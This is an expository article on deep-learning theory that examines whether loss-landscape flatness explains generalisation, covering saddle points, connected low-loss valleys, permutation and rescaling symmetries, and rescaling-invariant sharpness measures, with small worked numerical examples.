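# Gradient descent as a search for stable minima: what loss-landscape geometry explains about learned solutions, and what it does not

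## Training as descent on a loss surface

Gradient descent searches for low points of a function by repeatedly working out which way is downhill and taking a small step in that direction. Augustin-Louis Cauchy suggested it in 1847, and variants of it now train nearly every neural network. Trained networks often do well on data they were not trained on, and a common explanation is based on the shape of the function. Roughly, it holds that training settles in flat, stable low regions, and that the weights found there make good predictions.

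### Weights, loss and steps

A neural network is a formula containing many adjustable numbers, its weights. It turns an input x (the pixels of a photograph, say) into an output f_w(x) (a guess at what the photograph shows), where w stands for the whole list of weights. Training chooses w with the help of n examples, each an input xᵢ with its right answer yᵢ. A function ℓ scores how wrong an output is, and the training loss is the average score:

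L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss landscape is this function viewed as a surface over all possible settings of the weights, with one horizontal direction for each weight and the loss as the height. The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes, one per weight, and it points the way the loss climbs fastest. Gradient descent steps the opposite way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The number η is the learning rate. It multiplies the gradient to give the size of the step.

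A model with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can illustrate gradient descent. Its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the correct output 2. If the loss is half the squared error, L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², the slope with respect to each weight is w₁ + w₂ − 2. At the starting point (0, 0), the loss is 2 and both slopes are −2. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to (0.2, 0.2), where the loss is 1.28. Further steps approach (1, 1), where the loss is zero.

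The exact gradient needs every training example at every step, which is expensive when there are millions of them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes do with an estimate from a random batch of B examples. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, put the typical batch at 32 to 512. Wu (2025), in *Implicit Bias/Regularization I*, a set of lecture slides, splits the SGD step into the exact gradient and an error:

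w ← w − η(∇L(w) + ξ/√B)

Here ξ is random and averages to zero, so a batch four times as large halves its typical size. The size of ξ also depends on the current weights, because it reflects how much the gradients of individual examples differ there. Most large models are now trained with Adam or one of its variants, which also adapt the step size for each weight, but the basic scheme is the same.

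### Minima, saddles and curvature

Gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero. The shape of the loss surface around such a point depends on the second derivatives of the loss, which form the Hessian matrix H. Near the point, a small displacement δ of the weights changes the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the surface along a set of mutually perpendicular directions. Moving a small distance ρ along one of these directions, with curvature h, changes the loss by about ½hρ². The loss rises if h is positive, falls if h is negative, and stays the same to second order if h is zero.

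A minimum is a weight setting that no small change of the weights can improve on the training loss. A saddle point also has zero gradient, but the loss falls away from it in at least one direction and rises in another. The smallest network with a saddle has two weights in sequence and outputs a·w·x. If it is trained to return 1 for the input 1, its loss is ½(aw − 1)². At a = w = 0 both slopes are zero, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The loss falls if both weights increase together and rises if one increases while the other decreases. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that a single negative eigenvalue rules out a minimum. If all eigenvalues are positive, the point is a minimum. If some are zero and the rest positive, the Hessian alone doesn't determine whether the point is a minimum.

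Unless another measure is named, sharpness means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and flatness means low sharpness. In the earlier example with the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)², the Hessian has eigenvalue 2 along the direction (1, 1) and eigenvalue 0 along (1, −1), so the sharpness at the minimum (1, 1) is 2. Moving the weights 0.1 from that minimum in the steep direction raises the loss by 0.01, while moving them any distance in the other direction leaves the loss unchanged.

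### Too many exact fits

Every pair of weights along that free direction, where w₁ + w₂ = 2, fits the training example exactly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (100, −98). Suppose the true rule is to add the two inputs. For the new input (1, 0), the right answer is 1, but the three pairs return 1, 2 and 100. The training loss is zero for all three, so it gives no reason to prefer (1, 1).

The goal of training is a network that generalises, meaning that it does well on new examples from the same source as its training data. Researchers estimate how well it does by holding back some examples during training and measuring the error on them afterwards, called the test error. When a model has far more weights than training examples, there are typically infinitely many exact fits, and they differ in how well they generalise. Varma and Hassibi (2025) study selection among these fits in *Optimal Implicit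 Bias in Linear Regression*, for models like the one above but with many more weights.

Real networks have the same freedom. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes with 50,000 training images. With the true labels, and without the usual measures against overfitting, it classified every training image correctly and 85.75% of the test images. When trained on random labels, the same network again fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the 10% expected from guessing. The architecture can therefore fit a training set perfectly without learning anything that helps it classify new images.

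The random-label network fitted a different set of labels, though, so it is not an alternative fit to the true ones. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, one starting from random weights and the other from weights already trained on randomly labelled, partly blanked-out copies of the images. Both reached 100% accuracy on the correctly labelled training set, but on test images the first averaged 84.8% and the second 56.0%. Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, give an example small enough to plot. They trained a twelve-layer network with about 18,000 weights on five points taken, with a little noise, from a cubic curve. Ordinary training produced a simple curve through the points. By tampering with the training set,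 they also found weights that fit the same five points but overfit badly.

So something other than the training loss must determine which solution training reaches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines implicit regularisation as a preference among solutions that arises from the training algorithm, the starting point, how the weights parameterise the function and the path training takes, without an explicit penalty in the loss. The flat-minima account is one theory of where that preference comes from.

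### The account in four premises

Laid out in full, the account has four premises:

1. Training ends at a minimum of the training loss.
2. The optimiser selects among minima by their stability.
3. Flatness is a real property of the solution.
4. Flat solutions generalise better than sharp ones.

Most published versions are shorter. Wu presents the hypothesis to students as two claims, that SGD converges to flatter minima and that flatter minima generalise better. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, also use two claims, but their first is that gradient descent is biased towards minima with large volume, which they equate with flat ones. Premises 1 and 3 are usually left unstated, but the argument needs them. A preference among minima explains the outcome of training only if training reaches a minimum. Flatness can explain how a network treats new inputs only if it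 is a property of the function the network computes, and not merely of the particular parameter values that encode it.

Premise 4 is also a different sort of claim from the first three, because it connects the shape of the training loss to data that was not used to compute that loss. The first three concern the training loss and the algorithm that descends it, and one could in principle check them without new examples.

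The idea goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Flat Minima* (1997) and its shorter, earlier conference version, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays small and every setting gives almost the same function. They argued for flat minima on the basis of description length. Specifying a weight to within an eighth of its allowed range takes three bits, while specifying it to one part in 1,024 takes ten. Weights at a flat minimum can be imprecise, so the network has a shorter description, and a long-standing principle in statistics holds that shorter descriptions are less prone to overfitting. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not expect ordinary training to find such regions unaided, so they wrote an algorithm that adds a penalty for required precision to the training error. They compared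 it with several methods, including ordinary gradient training. On a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, the ordinary networks' test error exceeded the unavoidable minimum of 9.27% by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points. With the penalty, the excess was 0.00 to 0.25 points.

The claim that plain SGD selects the minima arose when the idea was revived around 2017. Keskar and colleagues compared small batches with large ones and proposed that the noise of small batches drives the weights out of sharp minima and lets them settle in flat ones. Wu, Zhu and E thought the noise mattered less than the landscape, and conjectured that nearly all starting points lead downhill to good minima. In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (2018), Wu, Ma and E asked instead which minima an optimiser with a given learning rate and batch size can remain at.

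### Three senses of "stable"

These proposals use more than one notion of stability. A recent review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), attributes three properties to flat minima, each with its own definition: SGD noise dislodges the weights from them less readily than from sharp minima, they tolerate disturbances to the weights, and they occupy a large volume.

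Dynamical stability means that a given optimiser, started near a minimum, stays near it. Stability depends on both the minimum and the optimiser, so changing the learning rate or the batch size can make a minimum unstable without changing the landscape. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, stability requires that the sharpness not exceed 2/η.

Perturbation robustness means that the loss stays low after a disturbance to the weights. The definition doesn't involve the optimiser, only how large the disturbance is and whether it points in a random direction or the one that raises the loss most.

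Volume is the amount of weight space filled by the low-loss region, or basin, around the minimum. Fan and colleagues bound this region with a loss threshold, set at 0.1 in most of their experiments, which they acknowledge is arbitrary. A basin defined this way is not the same as the set of starting points from which descent reaches the minimum. A basin twice as wide in each of N directions has 2^N times the volume, so differences in volume become enormous in high dimensions.

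A one-weight example from Wu, Ma and E separates dynamical stability from the other two. There are two training examples and two minima, at 0 and at 1. Near either minimum, the training loss is the squared distance from it, so a disturbance of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 at both, and both basins are 0.2 wide at a threshold of 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.7, gradient descent on the full loss stays at whichever minimum it starts near, but SGD with batches of one example stays only at 0. At 0, the two examples' losses have equal curvature, and every step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.4. At 1, the curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8. A step on the first example multiplies the distance by 0.86, and a step on the second overshoots and multiplies it by 1.66. One step on each leaves the weight 1.43 times as far from 1, so SGD moves away and ends up at 0.

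Conversely, a minimum can be dynamically stable for an optimiser but not at all robust if the learning rate is small enough. Suppose a one-weight minimum has a curvature of 1,000 and η is 0.001. Gradient descent reaches the bottom in a single step and stays there, yet moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 5.

When there are many weights, a minimum can be less robust to the worst-case disturbance than another and still have a basin of far greater volume. For example, in a space of 100 weights, one minimum might have curvature 1 in every direction, and a second might have curvature 100 in one direction and 0.01 in the other 99. By the usual definition, the second is 100 times as sharp, and a disturbance of length 0.1 in the worst direction raises the loss by 0.5 there, compared with 0.005 at the first. But the width of a basin along any direction is proportional to one over the square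 root of the curvature, so the second basin is ten times narrower in one direction and ten times wider in the other 99, which gives it 10⁹⁸ times the volume. A disturbance in a random direction raises the loss by nearly the same amount on average at both minima. Keskar and colleagues found similarly lopsided curvature around the sharp minima they examined, where the loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the dimensions in their example, and was relatively flat in most other directions.

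Learning theory uses "stability" in yet another sense. Uniform stability, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, measures how much replacing a single training example changes a learning algorithm's result. It does not describe the loss surface around a minimum.

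## The shape of the low-loss region: saddles, valleys and connected minima

With millions of weights, the low-loss region is more like a system of connected valleys than a set of separate bowls, and networks trained separately often lie in the same valley. Drawings of loss landscapes usually show many such bowls, some wide and some narrow, because a drawing can show only two weights. Talk of an optimiser choosing among minima suggests the same picture.

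### Saddle points

Researchers long worried that gradient descent would get stuck in a poor minimum, one with a much higher loss than the best available. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that such minima should be rare in high dimensions and saddle points common. At a typical point of zero gradient, each eigenvalue of the Hessian is either positive or negative, and a minimum needs all of them to be positive. If the signs were independent coin flips, the chance of a minimum would be one in four with two weights and about one in 10³⁰ with a hundred. But the eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent, and the probability that one is positive varies with the loss. For random Gaussian functions, earlier work in statistical physics had found that the fraction of negative eigenvalues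 at points of zero gradient rises with the loss, so nearly all minima lie close to the lowest loss.

A network's loss is not a random function, so Dauphin and colleagues checked the prediction on a small network with one hidden layer, using shrunken images from CIFAR-10 and the handwritten-digit collection MNIST. They found points of zero gradient with Newton's method, which can converge to saddles as readily as to minima. As predicted, the fraction of negative eigenvalues rose with the error. But the eigenvalues did not quite follow the predicted distribution, and a large share of them were zero.

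Gradient descent rarely stops at a saddle. For example, a two-weight network with output a·w·x and loss ½(aw − 1)² has a saddle at a = w = 0. From a start exactly on the line a = −w, small steps converge to the saddle, but a random start has probability zero of lying on that line. Any other start near the saddle has some component along (1, 1), where the curvature is −1. Each step multiplies that component by about 1 + η, where η is the learning rate, so descent moves away from the saddle. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves more generally that, with a random start and a small enough fixed learning rate, gradient descent almost surely reaches a local minimum unless the loss falls forever. The proof assumes that every saddle is strict, meaning that at least one direction has negative curvature. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to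 functions whose points of zero gradient are not isolated.

Escape from a saddle can still be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1, a displacement grows a hundredfold in about 48 steps if the curvature is −1, but takes about 4,600 steps if it is −0.01. Dauphin and colleagues pointed out that the resulting plateaus can be mistaken for minima. Even simple networks can have saddles that are not strict. In a network with three weights in sequence and output a·b·w·x, every second derivative of the loss is zero at the origin, so the theorem does not apply. The argument also concerns only training loss, so it does not rule out minima that generalise badly, such as those Liu and colleagues reached.

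### The zero-loss set

The minima of an overparameterised network are typically not isolated, unlike those of the random functions in the saddle argument. Fitting one training example exactly imposes one equation on the weights, f_w(xᵢ) = yᵢ. With p weights and n equations, the solutions generically form a set of dimension p − n, just as one equation in three unknowns usually gives a surface and two give a curve. This dimension is correct wherever the n gradients ∇f_w(xᵢ) are linearly independent. Elsewhere the set may cross itself, and measuring its size requires a subtler quantity, the learning coefficient.

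A classifier with ten outputs has ten numbers to fit per image, or 500,000 for the CIFAR-10 training set. If the network of 1,649,402 weights that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained had to hit a fixed target with every output, its zero-loss set would have about 1.15 million dimensions. (Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, can approach zero but never reach it, so in practice the set is a region of very low loss.)

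The Hessian reflects the same count. If the loss is half the squared error and the fit is exact, then

H = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ = ∇f_w(xᵢ).

A sum of n such terms has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, so at least p − n are zero. The Hessian of a trained classifier typically has many eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers far above the rest. These outliers appear when many examples have similar gradients. Suppose 1,000 examples fall into ten groups of 100, with gradients of length 1 that are identical within a group and perpendicular between groups. The Hessian then has ten eigenvalues of 0.1, and all the others are zero. Small differences within the groups would make some of those zeros slightly positive.

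The loss surface around an exact fit is a valley with a few steep walls and a floor of very many dimensions. Sharpness measures the steepness of the steepest wall. Every point on the floor is a minimum, because the loss cannot go below zero.

The dimension count does not determine whether the set of minima is connected. In the two-weight network, the exact fits form the curve aw = 1, which has one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. Any path between the branches must pass through a = 0 or w = 0, where the loss is ½.

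A second hidden unit connects the two branches. The output is then (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)x, and we can start with a₁ = w₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Raising a₂ to 1 while lowering a₁ to 0 at the same rate leaves the output unchanged. The first unit now has no effect on the output, so w₁ can move from 1 to −1. Lowering a₁ to −1 while returning a₂ to 0, again at the same rate, then puts the first unit on the other branch, with the loss at zero throughout.

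In *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, Baturin (2026) uses spare units in much this way. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), bounded first-layer weights and a penalty on the output weights. With m hidden units and d inputs, the rise in loss needed to connect two near-optimal solutions shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/(d+1)). This guarantee is weak because, with ten inputs, halving the bound takes 2,048 times as many units. Baturin also cites a stronger result by Nguyen for deep networks with piecewise-linear units. If the network is wide enough relative to the number of training examples, all weight settings with training loss below any chosen level form a single connected set.

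### Paths between trained networks

Theorems about very wide networks don't settle what happens at ordinary sizes. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained two networks from different random starting points and connected them with a path made of two straight segments. They kept the two ends fixed. The bend between the segments was a third set of weights, which began halfway between the two networks. At each step they picked a random point on the path, computed the loss there and moved the bend to reduce it. For several kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes), they found a path along which training loss and test error were nearly constant, a phenomenon called mode connectivity.

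Along the direct line between the same networks, by contrast, test error on CIFAR-10 peaked at 66% to 90%, depending on the architecture. Guessing would give 90%. A slice of the surface along that line would show two bowls separated by a high ridge, even though there is a path around the ridge.

A path between two minima on the curve aw = 1 can have a much lower peak loss if it bends once. The loss peaks at 0.158 on the straight line from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2), but it never exceeds 0.008 if the path bends at (1, 1).

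More than one low-loss path can connect the same two networks. When Garipov and colleagues fitted two paths to one pair of networks, the paths' bends were 29.6 apart, while the networks were 50 apart. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many separately trained networks.

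### Relabelling the hidden units

Part of the rise in loss along the straight line between two minima comes from the way hidden units are ordered. Exchanging two hidden units in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different point in weight space but the same function, a property called permutation symmetry.

A network with two ReLU units, one with incoming and outgoing weights (1, 1) and the other with (−1, −1), outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Swapping the units gives a second network with the same output. Halfway between the two networks, every weight is zero and so is the output. The straight line between them therefore has a barrier, even though they differ only in how their units are labelled. Relabelling the units of one network removes the barrier.

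The loss barrier between two networks is the largest amount by which the loss along the straight line between their weights exceeds the value interpolated from the losses at its ends. When the barrier is about zero, the networks are linearly mode connected. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that for sufficiently wide networks, the hidden units of most solutions found by SGD can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of these solutions. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible reorderings for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units.

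They tested the conjecture with fast approximate methods for matching units. The quickest reorders the units of one network, layer by layer, to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. After matching, the barrier vanished on MNIST and between very wide residual networks (a standard type of image classifier) on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it fell by 67%. A barrier remained between networks of ordinary width on CIFAR-10, and the methods also failed to remove the barrier early in training. These failures don't refute the conjecture, because the search may have missed a suitable relabelling.

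Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions by hand that no relabelling connects linearly, so linear connectivity after relabelling is a property of the solutions SGD finds, not of the whole landscape. Matching two networks at a time also tests only what *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) calls the weak form of this connectivity, in which the relabelling may depend on the pair. For all the networks to share a single basin, each would need one relabelling that works with all the others at once.

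More recent work suggests that relabelling is neither always necessary nor always sufficient. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged pairs of very wide networks without relabelling. For a residual network at 32 times its usual width on CIFAR-10, the loss barrier was 0.087, compared with 0.173 with relabelling. These figures depend on recalibrating the averaged network's confidence, because averaging shrinks its outputs. Without recalibration, its loss stayed clearly higher than that of the originals. They also found that each layer's output in the averaged network is roughly a scaled-down sum of the corresponding outputs in the two originals. A wide enough layer can hold two different sets of features without much interference.

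Relabelling alone is not enough to align transformers, the architecture behind language models. Their layers read from and write to a shared list of numbers, and rotating that list doesn't change the network's function if the weights that read and write it are rotated to match. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, therefore searched over rotations as well as permutations, and tuned the alignment to lower the loss near the middle of the line. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, added a bend to the aligned path. They trained small GPT-2-style language models with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and the newer Muon, which evens out each update across the directions of a weight matrix.

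| Networks and data | No alignment | Permutations only | With rotations | With rotations and a bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformers, CIFAR-10 (Theus and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 | – |
| Image transformers, CIFAR-100 (Theus and colleagues) | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 | – |
| Small GPT-2, books (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 | – |
| Small GPT-2, books, AdamW (Zhang, Kim and colleagues) | – | – | 0.34 | 0.05 |
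| Small GPT-2, books, Muon (Zhang, Kim and colleagues) | – | – | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The numbers are loss barriers on held-out data. The language models still have a barrier of 0.3 to 0.4 along the straight line after the best alignment, so for them the evidence favours a connected valley over a single bowl. All of these models are small, with about 50 million weights or fewer.

In mixture-of-experts models, whole subnetworks can be relabelled as well as individual units. Some layers of these models contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each contributes. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) matched the experts first and then the units inside each. With four experts, the order its method chose on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 achieved at least 96% of the barrier reduction possible with the best of the 24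 orders. This is an easier test than the others, because only the mixture-of-experts layers were trained separately and the networks shared the rest of their weights.

In the GPT-2 experiments, models trained with different optimisers were still connected. Zhang, Kim and colleagues measured losses between 3.48 and 3.55 along a path from an AdamW model to a Muon model. They also proved that the connection can fail in a very narrow network. With two hidden units and one specially constructed dataset, the exact fits split into separate pieces, AdamW and Muon tend to reach different pieces, and every path between those pieces reaches a loss of at least ½.

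### Connected networks can differ

Networks connected by a path of low loss can still be different solutions. For example, if a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on the single input (1, 1), the data fix only the sum of the weights. Its exact fits therefore form a straight line with no loss barrier, but they give different predictions on new inputs.

Realistic networks can have the same kind of freedom. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that the inputs reaching a layer often occupy only a few of the available dimensions. Changing the weights can then leave the layer's output almost unchanged on those inputs but alter it substantially on others.

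Networks along a path between two trained networks also make different mistakes. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of a path with those of a network further along it, which helps only if the two networks make different mistakes. When the second network was at least about 40% of the way along, averaging worked as well as it did for the two separately trained networks at the ends. Moving along the path therefore changed which images the network got wrong, even though its error rate stayed about the same.

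The error rate can also change, though only slightly in the clearest measurements. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) matched 50 pairs of wide residual networks and moved each network a tenth of the way towards its partner. Test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average, while moving the same distance in a random direction had no effect.

In the AdamW–Muon experiment, the internal structure of the network changed much more than the loss. Zhang, Kim and colleagues found that the stable rank of a weight matrix rose from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end. Stable rank is high when a matrix acts with similar strength in many directions. On text from a different source than the training data, some networks in between had a lower loss than interpolating between the two ends would predict.

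Connected solutions can also have larger differences in test error. Where Nguyen's theorem applies, the connected set contains every low-loss solution, including any that generalise as badly as those Liu and colleagues found. In these cases, a network's connection to one that generalises well is not evidence that it also generalises well.

For wide networks, asking which minimum training selects therefore often means asking where on a connected set it ends up. This changes what the flat-minima account has to explain, because an optimiser can reach a flatter minimum without climbing out of a sharp one if it can drift along the valley floor to a place where the walls are less steep. The full gradient is zero wherever the loss is exactly zero, so any drift there must come from the size of the steps, the noise in them or something else about the training procedure.

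## What flatness means, and why rescaling changes it

The loss can rise steeply around one point on a valley floor and gently around another, even when every point on the floor encodes exactly the same function. This challenges the premise that flatness is a real property of the solution, though how seriously depends on how one measures flatness.

### Curvature and loss increase

Three common measures reduce the Hessian's eigenvalues h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ … to a single number. The largest eigenvalue, h₁, is what sharpness usually means. The trace, h₁ + h₂ + …, is the total curvature, so many small eigenvalues can count for as much as one large one. The Frobenius norm, √(h₁² + h₂² + …), also includes every eigenvalue, but squaring makes the large ones count for more. In the earlier comparison of two 100-weight minima, the one with a single dominant curvature is 100 times as sharp as the one with equal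 curvatures. Its Frobenius norm is ten times as high, and the traces are almost equal, at 100.99 and 100.

Other measures disturb the weights by some ε and record how far the loss rises. The worst-case version takes the largest rise within a radius ρ:

max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

The average-case version adds random noise with standard deviation ρ to every weight and takes the mean rise in loss. At a minimum, and for small ρ, the worst-case rise is about ½ρ² times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and the average rise is about ½ρ² times its trace. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that away from a minimum, the gradient dominates the worst case but cancels out of the average. Worst-case sharpness at a small radius may therefore mostly measure the gradient if training stopped early.

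### One function, many sharpnesses

The two-weight network that fits a single example, with its weights now called a and b, has the loss

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

At every exact fit, ab = 1, so the network multiplies its input by 1. The Hessian there has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 in both off-diagonal entries. One eigenvalue is zero, in the direction (a, −b), which runs along the curve of minima. The other is a² + b², in the direction (b, a), which crosses the curve. Because only one eigenvalue is nonzero, the trace and the Frobenius norm also equal a² + b².

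The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). A disturbance of length 0.1 can raise the loss by 0.011 at the first point and by 0.50 at the second, where it can reduce the smaller weight to zero. Yet the two points give identical outputs on every input, so they have the same test error on any data.

### The general argument

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that all ReLU networks have this freedom. A ReLU unit satisfies ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive α, so multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the function unchanged. However, second derivatives within the first layer are divided by α², those within the second are multiplied by α², and those mixing the two layers stay the same. At a minimum where the Hessian isn't zero, at least one diagonal entry is positive, and a suitable α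 makes that entry arbitrarily large. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so every such minimum has arbitrarily sharp equivalents.

Counting more eigenvalues doesn't help much, because in deeper networks rescaling can push all but n of the nonzero eigenvalues past any bound, where n is the number of weights in the smallest layer. Measuring sharpness within a fixed radius ρ doesn't help either. Rescaling can shrink a layer's weight vector to length ρ, and a disturbance of that size can then set the layer to zero and leave a network with constant output. Volume makes every such minimum look flat, because the low-loss region around it is infinitely large. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar counterexample for one of the measures Keskar and colleagues used, which is based on the worst disturbance within a random subspace only.

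Their second argument does not depend on symmetry. The same family of functions can be described in different coordinates, and changing coordinates multiplies the curvature at a minimum by the square of the old coordinate's derivative with respect to the new one. Suppose a one-weight loss has minima at θ = 1 and θ = 8, both with curvature 1. If the program instead stores η, where θ = η³, the minima are at η = 1 and η = 2, with curvatures 9 and 144. The curvatures now differ by a factor of 16, although the two minima still represent the same functions.

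Layer-by-layer rescaling is one of many ways to change a real network's weights without changing its outputs. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey many other such symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Each ReLU unit can be rescaled by its own factor. In a transformer's attention layers, which compare pairs of positions in the input, any invertible matrix can transform one set of weights if its inverse transforms the other. In a classifier that ends in a softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities), adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves every predicted probability unchanged. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) proves that such a shift can still make one proxy for flatness arbitrarily large.

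### What the argument rules out

Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make it arbitrarily sharp without changing the function it computes. Raw sharpness is therefore not a property of that function, and low sharpness is not necessary for good generalisation.

It is harder to show that low sharpness doesn't guarantee good generalisation. On the curve ab = 1, sharpness has no upper limit, but it never falls below 2. More generally, if the two layers' shares of the trace are t₁ and t₂, rescaling changes the total to t₁/α² + α²t₂, which is never less than 2√(t₁t₂). *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) states that rescaling can make the trace arbitrarily large or small, but in the two-weight example it can only make the trace arbitrarily large. Rescaling alone therefore doesn't produce a very flat network that generalises badly. Using a different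 construction, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found settings in which even some of the flattest two-layer ReLU networks fail to generalise, in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*.

Some common designs remove the lower limit too. Weight normalisation stores a weight vector as a length s and a direction v/‖v‖, so the length of v has no effect on the function. Multiplying v by a positive number c divides the curvature in its directions by c², so Dinh and colleagues could make any minimum as flat or as sharp as they wanted.

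Raw sharpness still has two uses. One is to determine where an optimiser can stay. Its dependence on coordinates is not a defect here, because gradient descent takes its steps in the same coordinates that define the Hessian, and rescaling therefore changes the optimiser's behaviour too. Gradient descent can stay at (1, 1) with any learning rate below 1, but at (10, 0.1) only with one below about 0.02.

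Comparing solutions that training actually reaches also remains meaningful. Dinh and colleagues built their sharp equivalents by hand, and training need not end at such points. On L(a, b), descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.5) therefore ends at (1, 1), and a run can end at (10, 0.1) only if a² − b² starts at about 100. If a standard way of initialising and training networks keeps their layers in similar proportions, sharpness could still distinguish between the functions they learn. Dinh and colleagues acknowledged reports that, among minima found by standard training, those that generalise well tend to be flatter.

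### Measures that survive rescaling

One repair is to measure disturbances relative to the size of each weight. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, defined adaptive sharpness, which in its simplest form is the largest rise in loss over all disturbances with

Σᵢ (εᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ²

In the two-weight example, changing a by a fraction s and b by a fraction t changes the output from 1 to (1 + s)(1 + t), whatever a and b are. With ρ = 0.1, the largest rise in the loss is 0.011 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). For small ρ, multiplying each entry Hᵢⱼ of the Hessian by |wᵢwⱼ| and taking the largest eigenvalue gives the same result. This eigenvalue is 2 everywhere on the curve.

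Keskar and colleagues had already used a similar measure, which lets each weight vary by up to a small multiple of |wᵢ| + 1. Kwon and colleagues treat it as a special case of their own measure, while Andriushchenko and colleagues say that it only reduces the sensitivity to rescaling. The second view is correct, because the added 1 keeps the measure from being fully invariant. With a multiple of 0.1, the worst rise in loss is 0.097 at (1, 1) and 0.886 at (10, 0.1), still a ninefold difference.

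Adaptive sharpness corrects for scaling but not the other symmetries. Suppose the product ab becomes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, as in a linear network with two hidden units. The settings a = b = (1, 0) and a = b = (0.71, 0.71) differ by a rotation and compute the same function. Raw sharpness is 2 at both, but adaptive sharpness is 2 at the first and 1 at the second. Attention layers allow the same kind of rotation, so neither measure is invariant to all of a transformer's symmetries.

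Relative flatness, which Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, weights the curvature of a single layer by the size of its weights:

κ = Σ (w_s · w_t) tr(H_st), summed over all pairs of rows s and t

Here w_s is the row of weights leading into unit s, and H_st holds the second derivatives with respect to rows s and t. Despite the name, a high κ means a sharp solution. For a layer with one output unit, κ is the squared length of the weights times the trace of that layer's Hessian. In the example, this gives b² · a² = 1 for either layer.

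The formula comes from the fact that, if a layer with weights w receives features φ, changing the features to φ + Aφ has the same effect as changing the weights to w + wA. A network that is robust to certain changes in the weights is therefore also robust to the corresponding changes in the features. We can draw conclusions about new examples from this only if the training data are representative and the right answer stays the same under small changes in the features. Petzka and colleagues state both conditions, and in synthetic data where the second did not hold, κ did not correlate with the gap between training and test loss. Scaling the units that feed the layer can still change κ unless one first standardises their outputs.

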